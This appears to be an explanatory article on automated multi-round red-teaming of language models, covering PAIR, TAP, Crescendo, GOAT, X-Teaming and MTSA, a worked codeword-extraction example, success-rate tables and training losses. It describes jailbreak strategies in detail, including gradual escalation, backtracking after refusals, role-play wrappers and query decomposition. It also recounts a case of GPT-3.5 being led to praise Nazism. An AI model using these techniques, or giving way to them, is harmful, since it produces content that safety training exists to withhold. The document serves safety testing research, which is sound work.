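# Training attacker models for multi-round red-teaming of language models

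## Attacker, target and judge: how an automated multi-round test works

Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail, so that its developers can fix the failures. With a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, the failure is usually a reply that safety training should have prevented, such as instructions for a weapon or somebody's private data. Researchers call an input or conversation that draws out such a reply a jailbreak. Red-teaming also covers other failures. *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quotes the 2023 US executive order on AI, which defined red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI ..." and counted discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour among the flaws.

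People can do this work by hand, typing messages and reading the replies, but they are expensive and miss things. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took down after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse but overlooked that one. To complement human testers, Perez and colleagues proposed having a language model write the test messages and a classifier grade the replies. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, add that an automated attack exposes a more serious flaw than a manual one, because it scales and people who understand nothing about language models can run it. Retraining a model can also introduce new flaws, so developers want a test they can run again.

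Most early automated attacks used a single prompt. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *MTSA* that a single prompt makes the attacker's intention easy to see, whereas a conversation lets the attacker spread it over several harmless-looking messages. Researchers disagree about how much this helps in practice, but it is why they build attackers that can hold a conversation.

### The loop

In an automated test, an attacker model writes adversarial messages to a target model, which is the model under test, and a judge decides whether a reply counts as a failure. The judge can be a person, a search for stock refusal phrases, a classifier, or another language model with written criteria. The tester gives the attacker a goal, which describes the forbidden output it should get from the target.

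The attacker then writes a message, the target replies, and the attacker writes again. One message and its reply make a round. A complete conversation aimed at one goal is an attempt, and each new attempt starts from the beginning.

The notation of Guo and colleagues keeps track of which model has access to what. Write *x* for the goal, *q*₁ for the attacker's message in round 1, *r*₁ for the target's reply, and so on. At round *h* the attacker works from a state that holds the goal and every earlier round:

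*s*ₕ = {*x*, *q*₁, *r*₁, …, *q*ₕ₋₁, *r*ₕ₋₁}

The target's state holds the same earlier rounds plus the new message *q*ₕ, but not *x*, so the target has to work out from the messages alone whether the conversation is leading toward harm. Some attackers also write a thought before each message, in which they briefly assess the conversation and plan the next step. The target never sees these thoughts.

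Designs differ in when the judge evaluates replies. In *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), success depends only on the last reply of the conversation. A follow-up system, *SEMA-Auto* (2026), distinguishes that final judge from an "in-loop" evaluator, which scores every reply during the conversation so that an interactive attacker can use the score to choose its next move.

### A codeword in three rounds

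Suppose a developer has told the target to keep the codeword "heron" from all users. The goal *x* is to obtain the codeword, which the attacker does not have. The judge checks each reply for the word "heron".

In round 1 the attacker's state contains only *x*. The attacker reasons that a plain question will show how the target guards the codeword, so its message asks for the word outright. The target replies that it has a codeword but cannot share it. The judge's verdict is no failure.

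In round 2 the state is {*x*, *q*₁, *r*₁}. In its thought, the attacker notes that the target withheld the word but talked about it freely, so a question about its meaning might work. Its message asks what sort of thing the word refers to, and the target replies that it is a wading bird. The judge again finds no failure because "heron" does not appear, although a stricter judge might object to the hint.

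In round 3, the attacker uses the target's hint. It reasons that there are few common wading birds and that the target apparently treats hints as permitted. It then lists five wading birds and asks which one the hint described. The target answers that it was the heron. The judge marks this reply as a failure, and the attempt ends.

The useful part of the transcript for the developer is round 2, where the target failed one reply before the judge detected anything. Training the target to refuse only the last question would not prevent the hint in round 2.

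### Counting successes

One transcript documents one weakness, so to compare attackers or targets, testers run many goals and report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of goals for which the judge finds a failure. An attacker that succeeds on 60 of 200 goals has an ASR of 30%. ASR@k is the share of goals for which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, ASR@k would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so an attacker that succeeds on one attempt in five would reach 89% with ten attempts. Real goals vary in difficulty, which lowers this figure, but the gap between one-shot and best-of-several rates is still large enough that Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) warn against comparing them in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Attempts are also easy to confuse with rounds, but rounds share one conversation history, whereas the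 target carries nothing over from one attempt to the next. The accuracy of an ASR also depends on the judge. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested evaluators on the same 520 replies from one model and got rates from 1.9% to 7.7%.

### Scripts, prompted models and trained models

The attacker can be a fixed script instead of a language model. The script is a set of rules that turns any goal into a prepared series of messages. Experts have to write the rules, and the attacks tend to look alike.

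A prompted model is an ordinary language model given instructions that set out the goal and usually some known strategies. Its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, do not change. *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (2024) describes a prompted attacker that reasons before each message. A trained model's weights have been changed by practice in attacking or by examples of attacks, so its skill depends less on its instructions.

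Attackers also differ in whether they read the target's replies. An adaptive attacker does, as in the codeword test, where it had no reason to list birds until it read *r*₂. An open-loop attacker writes all its messages in advance from the goal alone, so it would have needed a route to the codeword that worked whatever the target answered. Feng and colleagues still chose an open-loop design for their trained attacker, because it makes the search smaller and requires less computation, and because a target's evasive replies can lead an adaptive attacker away from its goal. Fixed scripts are normally open-loop, while trained models can be either.

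### From crowdworkers to prompted attackers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, is the reference point for large-scale human red-teaming. In the study, 324 US crowdworkers produced 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. Each worker held an open-ended conversation with an assistant and tried to make it behave badly. Most conversations lasted one to four rounds. After every message the interface showed two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances per message to elicit a harmful reply. It also gave the researchers thousands of labelled pairs, which they used to train a preference model that scores replies for harmlessness.

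Models trained to maximise this score grew harder to attack as they grew larger. Plain models and models with only a safety prompt showed no such trend. Overall, the hardest systems to attack were those that drafted sixteen replies and kept the two that the preference model rated least harmful, though Ganguli and colleagues noticed that these systems often avoided harm by giving evasive replies.

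The human data had problems that also arise with machines. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some reused one template with the nouns swapped because they earned more by finishing tasks faster. People also disagreed about what counted as success. When the researchers had 1,000 conversations rated again, agreement among the raters was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Ganguli and colleagues called fully manual red-teaming expensive and possibly slow at scale, and left a comparison with automated methods for future work.

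A year later, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) presented PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). A prompted attacker writes a candidate prompt, the target answers, and a judge scores the answer. If the answer is not a jailbreak, the prompt, answer and score go back to the attacker, which writes a better candidate. The attacker receives the full history of attempts, but the target receives only the current candidate, so PAIR makes a series of one-round attempts, even though Guo and colleagues list it among multi-round attacks.

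With at most 90 queries per goal, PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 goals against the open model Vicuna, 48% against GPT-4, 4% against Llama-2 and none against Claude 2. GCG, a method that needs access to the target's weights and searches for often meaningless strings of characters, used about 256,000 queries per goal and reached 56% on Vicuna. The PAIR figures may be too low, because the judge, an open classifier called Llama Guard, missed 47% of the jailbreaks when checked against the majority verdict of three human experts. Chao and colleagues had checked six judges this way and chose Llama Guard, which wrongly flagged only 7% of the harmless cases.

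Mehrotra and colleagues extended PAIR into TAP, or Tree of Attacks with Pruning. At each step, the attacker writes several variants of a prompt. An evaluator model discards the unpromising ones before the target sees them, and the variants that score best after the target's reply become the starting points for the next step. Against GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of goals with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and 37.7 queries for the best earlier method. Without branching, success against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Removing pruning lowered success by at most 12 points but nearly doubled the number of queries.

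### Training an attacker

PAIR and TAP don't change the attacker's weights, so whatever the attacker learns about a target while pursuing one goal is lost when it starts the next. Training is a way to retain that knowledge. Perez and colleagues had already trained attackers before PAIR, in early 2022, against a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. Their baseline was a prompted model that wrote half a million conversation-opening questions, 3.7% of which drew an offensive reply.

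Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. The developer collects examples of good output, and training adjusts the model's weights so that it becomes more likely to produce similar text. Perez and colleagues used questions that had already worked as their examples. For a multi-round attacker, the examples can be entire conversations, including the attacker's thoughts, and Guo and colleagues start training their attacker this way. The weakness of this method is that a model that learns by imitation tends to stay close to its examples.

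Preference training uses pairs. Both outputs respond to the same situation, one is better, and training shifts probability from the worse to the better. Nobody has to write an ideal answer. In the codeword test, a pair might consist of two possible messages for round 2, one asking what the word refers to and one repeating the blunt demand. If only the question about meaning leads to a leak later on, it becomes the preferred example. (Ganguli and colleagues used their pairs differently, to train a separate model that scores replies.)

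In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The variant that Feng and colleagues use samples a group of attacks on the same goal and makes each one more or less likely according to how its score compares with the group's average. The attacker can find strategies that aren't in anyone's examples. But conversations are awkward to score because the reward often arrives only at the end. In the codeword test, for example, the judge gave round 2 no reward, even though that message made the leak possible.

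Reinforcement learning can also produce an attacker that repeats one trick. The most aggressive attacker that Perez and colleagues trained drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, over ten times the baseline rate, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) calls this mode collapse and describes it as a persistent risk of the approach. Developers usually limit it by penalising the attacker for drifting too far from its starting behaviour. With a stronger penalty, Perez and colleagues got questions about as difficult and varied as those of paid human adversaries, but the success rate was lower. A high ASR can therefore mean that the attacker has found one weakness and exploited it thousands of times, so developers of trained attackers also measure diversity, or how much the attacks differ from one another.

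The "multi-round" in MART (multi-round automatic red-teaming), which Suyu Ge and colleagues released in 2023, refers to iterations of training rather than turns of dialogue. Each iteration updates the weights of both the attacker and the target. Guo and colleagues class MART as a single-round dialogue method, so its attacker still sends only one message per attempt.

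## GOAT: a prompted attacker that reasons before every round

Unlike MART's attacker, the attacker in GOAT (Generative Offensive Agent Tester) holds a conversation with the target and is not trained to attack. Researchers at Meta released GOAT in October 2024 and published a revised paper at ICML in 2025. Its success rates are for models from 2023 and 2024, so they are useful for comparing methods but not for judging current systems.

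*Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, a paper by Meta researchers, criticises earlier automated attacks because most of them search for one perfect prompt, which few ordinary users would bother to write. People who want to get round a chatbot's refusals are more likely to try a trick they have seen online, look at the reply and then try another. GOAT imitates this behaviour. The researchers wanted it to test known types of attack at scale, leaving human testers free to explore new ones.

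### What the attacker writes in each round

In every round the attacker produces four pieces of text in a fixed order. It begins with an observation on the target's last reply, such as whether the target refused or complied only in part. It then writes a thought that relates this observation to the goal: how far the conversation has come and what is still missing. Next it picks a strategy and describes how to apply it. Last comes the message itself, which is the only part that the target receives. (GOAT's designers use "thought" only for the second piece, but the observation and the choice of strategy are just as private.)

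In round 3 of the codeword test, the attacker's observation would be that the target had described a wading bird, and its thought would be that a good guess might now be enough. Its strategy would be to offer a short list, and its message would name the five birds.

The software keeps two histories of the conversation, one for the attacker and one for the target. Only the attacker's history includes the goal and the reasoning, so the attacker looks like any other user to the target. The testing tool garak now includes a version of GOAT that also keeps two histories and, by default, limits the attacker to five messages per goal.

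One transcript in the Meta paper shows this cycle over five rounds against GPT-3.5. The attacker's goal was to get a poem praising Nazism and the Holocaust. After the first reply, the attacker observed that the poem mentioned the ideology but kept some moral doubt, so it changed the fictional setting. In round 4 the target wrote what the attacker wanted but then condemned it. The attacker noted the condemnation and used its final message to suppress it, and the target complied. Developers can also use the attacker's observations to see where the target gave way, although the attacker may misread a reply.

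### Where the strategies come from

*Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* uses seven human-written attack strategies, which the researchers took from manual testing and published work. Some dictate the form or wording of the reply. Others surround the forbidden request with harmless ones or ask for a safe answer alongside the unsafe one, and the rest wrap the request in fiction or role-play. The attacker's instructions give each strategy a name, a definition and example conversations. The researchers published only short definitions to avoid giving malicious users a working set of attacks.

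All seven descriptions stay in the attacker's instructions throughout the conversation, so if a role-play fails, the attacker can switch to a different strategy in the next round or combine two in the same message. A developer can add a new strategy by writing a description, without a training run.

In successful conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker usually opened with a hypothetical scenario. By the last round, its choices were spread more evenly over the seven strategies. The count leaves out failed conversations, which the attacker may have opened the same way, so it doesn't show that hypothetical scenarios work best.

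### Crescendo, the baseline

Meta's researchers compared GOAT with Crescendo, an attack that Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) of Microsoft had presented six months earlier in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. Crescendo uses a single strategy, gradual escalation. The attacker opens with a harmless general question connected to the goal. Each later message refers to something in the target's previous reply and asks for slightly more. Russinovich and colleagues compare this to the "foot-in-the-door" technique in psychology, in which a person who has agreed to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a larger one. They argue that it works on language models because the models tend to continue patterns and give weight to recent text, especially text they wrote themselves. Since no single message has to look harmful, a filter that checks user messages one at a time is likely to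 miss the attack.

If the target refuses, the attacker can backtrack by withdrawing the refused message and sending a reworded one. Russinovich and colleagues first tested the method by hand, with at most four attempts per task. They succeeded in 69 of 70 combinations of ten tasks and seven chat systems, though in two of these a filter caught the output afterwards. They then automated the method with a language model that writes the messages and receives feedback on the quality of each reply and whether the target is refusing. Automated Crescendo is therefore an adaptive attacker like GOAT, but it uses only one strategy.

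### The experiment

The goals came from JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 requests for harmful or forbidden content. *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* used an unnamed "helpful-only" model as the attacker. This model was trained to help with every request, including those on the border of harm, but its training included no examples of red-teaming. Each conversation stopped after five rounds so that it would fit into the smallest target's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

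After each conversation, a judge built on Llama 3 70B compared the replies with the goal. One unsafe reply anywhere in the conversation counted as a success. For comparison, the researchers rebuilt Crescendo with the same helpful-only attacker and allowed it five requests to the target. The attack success rates, in per cent, were as follows.

| Target | GOAT, one attempt | GOAT, ten attempts | Crescendo, one attempt | Crescendo, ten attempts |
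|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.7 | 91.6 | 40.0 | 80.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 46.6 | 87.9 | 31.7 | 70.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 30.7 | 85.3 | 22.6 | 72.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9 | 91.2 | 24.2 | 75.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.6 | 96.5 | 37.7 | 84.5 |

The 2025 version of *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* adds larger targets and gives an ASR@10 of 91% against Llama 3.1 70B and 94% against GPT-4o.

GOAT beat Crescendo on every target while using fewer model calls. Its attacker assesses the conversation's progress itself, so no separate judge has to run between rounds, which Meta's researchers say saves two-thirds of the model calls per round. But the five-round limit was harder on Crescendo, which needs time to escalate. The researchers found that Crescendo took more rounds than GOAT to reach its peak. Later papers have run Crescendo for longer: *PsychoPass* (2026) allowed eight rounds and two backtracks,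 and *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) allowed ten rounds and ten backtracks. GOAT's lead was measured in short conversations and might shrink in longer ones.

### One attempt and ten

GOAT's success rate nearly doubled against GPT-4 Turbo and almost tripled against Llama 2 when it had ten attempts at each goal instead of one. Language models choose their words partly at random, so repeated conversations about the same goal differ, and some end in a jailbreak. A developer who ran GOAT once per goal against Llama 2 would have recorded about 69 of the 100 goals as safe, but roughly 55 of those would have led to a jailbreak within ten attempts.

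The number of attempts also mattered more than the choice of attacker. Crescendo with ten attempts did better than GOAT with one on all five targets. Chouldechova and colleagues warn against such mismatched comparisons, and this one would wrongly rank Crescendo above GOAT.

Against GPT-4 Turbo, GOAT succeeded in 46.6% of single attempts. If every goal were equally hard, it would have reached 99.8% of goals within ten attempts, but it reached 87.9%. More attempts by the same attacker would probably make slow progress on the roughly 12 goals in 100 that GOAT did not reach in ten attempts, and a developer might do better with a different attacker.

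Part of the rise may also come from errors by the judge. Ten conversations of five rounds contain 50 replies, and one false alarm is enough to make a failed attack count as a success. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in a hundred, and its errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm on about 40% of the goals that the target had handled safely. Real errors are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but model judges do make mistakes in this setting. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* reports that the models scoring its Crescendo attacks did not always apply its definition of success, and it includes five attacks carried out by hand to be sure of the outcome. The same judge scored GOAT and Crescendo, so their ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

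### Does the reasoning help?

*Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (2024) doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning step. That would require running the same attacker with the same seven strategies and five rounds but without the observation and the thought, and the paper reports no such run. The comparison with Crescendo doesn't isolate the effect either, because GOAT also had seven strategies where Crescendo had one. The researchers write that their reasoning technique can also improve Crescendo, but they report no experiment that tests this.

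The reasoning plausibly helps, because the attacker has to keep track of long instructions, a goal and a growing conversation, and language models often handle complicated tasks better when they write out intermediate steps. But an attacker that skipped the reasoning could still adapt, since the target's last reply would still be in its history. Meta's researchers found that success rose as the conversation went on. They attribute this partly to the attacker's chance to adjust to the target's replies, but a longer conversation also gives any attacker more chances to succeed.

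### What prompting alone cannot do

GOAT can combine its strategies in ways that nobody planned, but it draws them from a list of seven that people wrote. It will probably miss a weakness that none of the seven targets, and a high success rate is not evidence that the list is complete. This limit is consistent with GOAT's purpose, since Meta's researchers designed it to cover known risks, but somebody has to keep the list up to date.

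Like PAIR and TAP, GOAT keeps nothing from one goal to the next. If an opening has failed on fifty goals in a row, the attacker is as likely as before to try it on the fifty-first. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this by adding a memory that guides the choice of attacks. Guo and colleagues later trained an attacker to write its thoughts.

It is also difficult to find a model willing to act as the attacker, because GOAT's instructions ask it to help produce harmful content, which safety training teaches models to refuse. Meta's researchers therefore used a helpful-only model, one without such training, which they say is more willing to conduct these conversations than Llama 2 70B. A developer without access to one has to find a substitute that also reasons well, since *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* describes attackers that sometimes replied to the description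 of a strategy instead of carrying it out. Success therefore depends heavily on the attacker model, and outsiders cannot repeat the experiment exactly because the paper does not name the one used.

### X-Teaming: planning and attacking as separate jobs

In GOAT, one model plans, attacks and assesses its own progress. *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also relies on prompting but divides this work among four components. Before the conversation starts, a planner, GPT-4o, writes a set of plans for each goal. Each plan has a persona, a context, a general approach and a path from a neutral topic to the goal. The planner writes the plans in batches and is given the earlier batches to avoid repetition. An attacker, the open model Qwen 2.5 32B, then follows one plan at a time in conversations of up to seven rounds.

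After every reply, a verifier, again GPT-4o, scores it from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). If the score stays the same or rises, the attacker moves to the next step of the plan. If it falls, a prompt optimiser rewrites the message up to four times, using written criticism of what went wrong. If the plan runs out before the round limit, the planner extends it based on the conversation so far.

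The main gain over a single attacker is variety. Rahman and colleagues measured how much plans for the same goal differ in meaning, and X-Teaming scored 0.702 while ActorAttack, an earlier automated method, scored 0.278. Using more plans also raised the success rate, from 70.7% with ten plans to 97.6% with forty, against a version of Llama 3 8B with extra training to resist multi-round attacks. But each plan starts a new conversation, so part of this increase comes from repeated attempts, as it did with GOAT. X-Teaming's 94.3% success rate against GPT-4o, with ten plans per goal, is therefore closer to an ASR@10 than to a one-attempt rate.

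The verifier's score also guides the attacker and the optimiser, and a score of 5 counts as a success. These two uses would be better kept separate, because the system can end up producing replies that GPT-4o rates highly but another judge would not. Rahman and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts with those of a separate classifier and found that the two agreed 84.5% of the time.

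## MTSA: training an attacker to think before each round

Guo and colleagues, most of them at the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen, trained an attacker to reason, whereas the attackers in GOAT and X-Teaming reason because they are instructed to. They presented their system, MTSA (Multi-Turn Safety Alignment), at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2025. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), a paper on training attackers, lists MTSA among the methods that build multi-round strategies into a model's weights.

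The training has two stages. In the first, which Guo and colleagues call thought-guided attack learning, a small open model learns from example conversations to write a thought before each message. In the second, this attacker talks to a target model and both models learn from the results, because the researchers wanted a safer target as well as a better attacker.

### Learning to write thoughts

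Guo and colleagues first sorted published multi-round attacks into four categories. Purpose inversion turns the request into its opposite so that it looks less harmful. Query decomposition splits the goal into smaller questions that each seem innocent. In role play, the attacker assumes an identity or sets up a scenario. In mixed mode, it switches between the other approaches during the conversation. The researchers wrote a few examples of each category by hand.

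Guo and colleagues found that a model trained only on such examples ignored the target's replies. The examples show which message followed which reply but not why, so a model may learn a message's wording and send it regardless of what the target has answered. The researchers therefore added a thought before each message, giving the reason for it.

To get enough training data, MTSA gave a language model the handmade examples, a goal and the current round number, and had it write a thought and a message. MTSA also instructed the model to build on the target's latest reply and vary its techniques. This produced 400 synthetic conversations.

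In the codeword test, a training example for round 2 would contain the goal, the first exchange, the thought that the target talks freely about the word, and the question about its meaning. Fine-tuning on this example makes the model more likely to write both the thought and the question after a similar exchange. The model writes the thought first, so the thought also influences the wording of the message.

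Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on attack conversations probably removes much of the need for a helpful-only model like GOAT's, because it makes the model less likely to produce anything unlike the examples, including refusals.

A stronger base model made little difference. Guo and colleagues repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared this attacker with the Zephyr one after one iteration. In round 3, where both did best, the target's replies had an average harm score of 3.20 with Qwen and 3.22 with Zephyr. (The scores appear to be GPT-4o's ratings, from 1 to 5.) Qwen's messages were more varied in every round. The researchers conclude that an attacker needs no exceptional ability as long as it can follow instructions and write inventively, though two models of the same size are weak evidence for this.

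### Why 100 conversations worked better than 400

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned separate attackers on 50, 100, 200 and all 400 conversations, choosing the conversations least similar to each other for the smaller sets. Each attacker then went through one iteration of the second stage. The researchers called the result from the set of 100 Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other set did better on harmfulness or diversity without doing worse on the other.

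The smaller set was meant to be a starting point from which diversity could still grow, but MTSA does not explain in detail why it would be. The likely reason is that the full set was repetitive. A model wrote all 400 conversations from the same few examples, so many of them presumably resembled each other. Fine-tuning gives more weight to patterns that occur more often, so an attacker trained on the full set would mostly learn the most common approaches. Removing near-duplicates gives the rarer approaches more weight.

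This matters for the second stage because preference training can only compare messages that the attacker writes. If it writes three versions of a message that all use the same pretext, comparing them provides little to learn from.

Training on a small set also changes the model less. Guo and colleagues report using batches of eight and three passes through the data. If each conversation counts as one example, those settings would give about 38 weight updates for 100 conversations and 150 for 400. The set of 50 may have been too small to teach all the strategies.

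The differences were slight, however. The researchers' chart of this experiment spans only about 0.3 points in harmfulness and 0.05 in diversity, and they report no repeat runs, so a different set might have done best in another run.

### Practice against a target

The second stage has three iterations. Guo and colleagues collected 2,073 goals from five public datasets and added 3,000 harmless prompts so that the target would also be trained to answer ordinary questions. Each iteration used 600 of the goals and 1,000 of the harmless prompts. The targets were Llama-2-7B-chat and Zephyr-7B-beta, which was also the attacker's starting model.

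For each goal, the attacker first holds a conversation of at most five rounds. The software then returns to a chosen round and has one of the models write something different there. Everything before that point stays the same, and the conversation continues from the new text to a new ending.

To train the attacker, the software selects rounds in which the target's reply was not very harmful. It samples new attacker messages for those rounds at a different temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. To train the target, it selects rounds with harmful replies. In the first iteration, the target was too unsafe to produce good alternatives alone, so the researchers had it rewrite those replies under a safety prompt. In later iterations, they used the target's own samples.

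A reward function then scores how each version of the conversation ended. The versions with the highest and lowest scores form a pair, and these pairs are the training data for both models. The updated attacker and target meet in the next iteration. (Some later systems train both sides simultaneously.)

The attacker's reward has two parts. The first is the probability that the classifier Llama Guard assigns to the target's reply being unsafe. The second is diversity in wording and meaning, which is meant to stop the attacker from repeating one trick. The target's reward comes from ArmoRM, an open reward model that balances safety against helpfulness, so a target that refused everything would score badly.

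Llama Guard missed nearly half of the jailbreaks in a test by PAIR's designers, so an attacker that learns from its scores will sometimes get no reward for a successful jailbreak. But Guo and colleagues measured their final success rates with a different judge, GPT-4o, so errors specific to Llama Guard should not inflate those rates.

### Scoring a reply by how the conversation ends

Guo and colleagues train the target on earlier rounds as well as its last reply, because harm builds up over a conversation. Training only on the last reply would miss earlier mistakes, such as the hint in the codeword test.

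Training on the last round also causes covariate shift, meaning that the training data differ systematically from what the model encounters in use. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) explains that the earlier rounds of a training conversation often come from a different version of the model. In use, the model has to continue from its own earlier replies, which it hasn't been trained to do.

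MTSA adopts the solution that Gao and colleagues devised for ordinary helpful conversations. The value *Q*(*s*, *r*) is the average final reward if the target gives reply *r* in state *s* and then carries on as usual. Many systems train a second model, called a critic, to estimate *Q*. Gao and colleagues instead return to state *s*, sample a second reply *r*′ and run both conversations to the end. The two conversations are identical up to *s*, so the difference between their final rewards is on average *Q*(*s*, *r*) − *Q*(*s*, *r*′). With text, returning to an earlier state only means feeding the partial conversation to the model again.

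The next step is to turn this difference into a change in probabilities. Let π_old be the model before the update and π_new the model after it. Training should raise *Q* without moving the model too far from π_old, and a number η sets how far it may move. The best compromise has a known form:

π_new(*r* | *s*) = π_old(*r* | *s*) · exp(η *Q*(*s*, *r*)) / *Z*(*s*)

Replies with a higher *Q* gain probability, and *Z*(*s*) rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. Computing *Z*(*s*) would require a sum over every possible reply, which is impossible in practice. But it is the same for *r* and *r*′, so it disappears when one takes logarithms and subtracts. What remains is the gap between two log-ratios:

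Δ = log [π_new(*r* | *s*) / π_old(*r* | *s*)] − log [π_new(*r*′ | *s*) / π_old(*r*′ | *s*)]

For the best compromise, Δ/η equals the difference in *Q*. Training replaces that difference with the difference between the final rewards, *R* − *R*′, and penalises any mismatch:

*L*_target = (Δ/η − (*R* − *R*′))²

Like Gao and colleagues' loss, this loss squares the whole difference between the change in probabilities and the difference in rewards, so it is zero when the two match.

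For example, suppose that in round 2 of the codeword test, reply *r* politely declines to discuss the codeword, and the conversation then ends safely with a final reward of 0.9. Reply *r*′ is the hint about a wading bird, after which the target reveals the word and the final reward is 0.3. With η = 1, the loss is 0.36 before the update, when Δ = 0, and zero when Δ = 0.6. If the two replies were equally likely before the update, the refusal would then be *e*^0.6 ≈ 1.82 times as likely as the hint. If training overshot to Δ = 1, the loss would be 0.16 and the next step would reduce Δ. A smaller η reduces the change needed, so with η = 0.5 the loss would be zero at Δ = 0.3.

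Neither reply contains the word "heron", but training still makes the hint less likely because of what came after it.

A single ending is a noisy measure of a reply, because a harmless reply can lead to a bad ending by chance, and training then makes that reply less likely. These errors tend to cancel out over many pairs. In the original method, Gao and colleagues choose the round at random and draw both replies independently from the current model. For MTSA, Guo and colleagues choose rounds that went badly, keep the best and worst endings, and use a safety prompt to get some of the replies in the first iteration. The reward gaps in MTSA's pairs are therefore probably larger than the true differences between the replies.

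Some evidence for the underlying method comes from outside red-teaming. Gao and colleagues used the method to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on simulated conversations, and the trained model did better in long conversations than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

### The attacker's loss

The attacker's pairs also depend on how conversations end, but Guo and colleagues use a different loss for them. It comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training that takes into account which of two outputs was better but not by how much. If *q*_w is the message that led to the better ending for the attacker and *q*_l the other, the loss is

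*L*_attacker = −log σ(β Δ)

where Δ is the same gap between log-ratios as before, now for *q*_w and *q*_l. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β, which Guo and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to the gap.

Before the update, Δ is 0 and the loss is 0.693. At Δ = 0.6, where the target's loss in the example was zero, the attacker's loss has fallen only to 0.664, so training continues to increase Δ. Training also pushes equally hard at the start whether the final rewards were 0.9 and 0.3 or 0.61 and 0.60. Guo and colleagues say they chose this loss to make the attacker more strategic, but they report no attacker trained with the target's loss for comparison. One reason for using different losses may be that the target has to keep its ordinary behaviour, while the attacker is free to change a great deal.

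The attacker's loss has no separate term for the thought, so it is unclear whether the second stage improves the attacker's planning or only its messages.

### How often the attacker succeeded

Guo and colleagues tested the attacker after each iteration against six target models, using 200 goals from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. This standard is strict, because a reply with clearly prohibited content gets a 4 if it doesn't fully deliver what the attacker wanted.

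The two strongest competing methods were earlier multi-round attacks. CoA (Chain of Attack) starts from a harmless question and moves gradually toward the harmful goal, and RedQueen hides the harmful intent over several rounds. The attack success rates, in per cent, were as follows.

| Target | CoA | RedQueen | MTSA, iteration 1 | MTSA, iteration 2 | MTSA, iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.0 | 63.0 | 64.5 | 68.5 | 72.0 |
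| GPT-4o | 63.5 | 58.5 | 65.0 | 64.5 | 66.5 |
| Claude 3.5 | 55.0 | 53.0 | 54.5 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 24.5 | 43.5 | 46.5 | 47.5 | 50.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 48.0 | 45.0 | 51.0 | 58.5 | 64.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 63.0 | 57.5 | 67.0 | 71.0 | 74.5 |
| Average | 51.0 | 53.4 | 58.1 | 61.1 | 63.9 |

On average the attacker improved with each iteration, but most of the improvement was on open models. Between the first and third iterations, its success rate rose by 8.2 points on the three open targets and by 3.5 points on the three closed ones. Its success rate against Claude 3.5 hardly changed, and finished one percentage point above CoA's, a difference of two goals out of 200. With 200 goals, a success rate near 56% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 7 points, so the results for Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o are not evidence that further training helped. The attacker was trained against two small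 open models, and some of what it learned may apply only to similar models.

The researchers report no success rate for the attacker before the first iteration, so there is no way to tell how much of the 58.1% came from imitating the 100 conversations and how much from the first round of practice.

The training and test goals may also overlap. The 2,073 training goals include 317 of AdvBench's 520, and Guo and colleagues do not say that they kept the 200 test goals separate. If they drew the test goals at random from all 520, about 122 were also in the training pool. This would favour MTSA over rival methods that were not trained on these goals.

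The rivals' scores depend heavily on the experimental setup. PAIR succeeded on 88% of goals against Vicuna in its designers' experiment but on 39.5% in this one, which used a different judge, different goals and possibly a different version of Vicuna. MTSA also scored lower when a different team reran it. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) reports that it averaged 25.1% on closed models and 37.9% on open ones.

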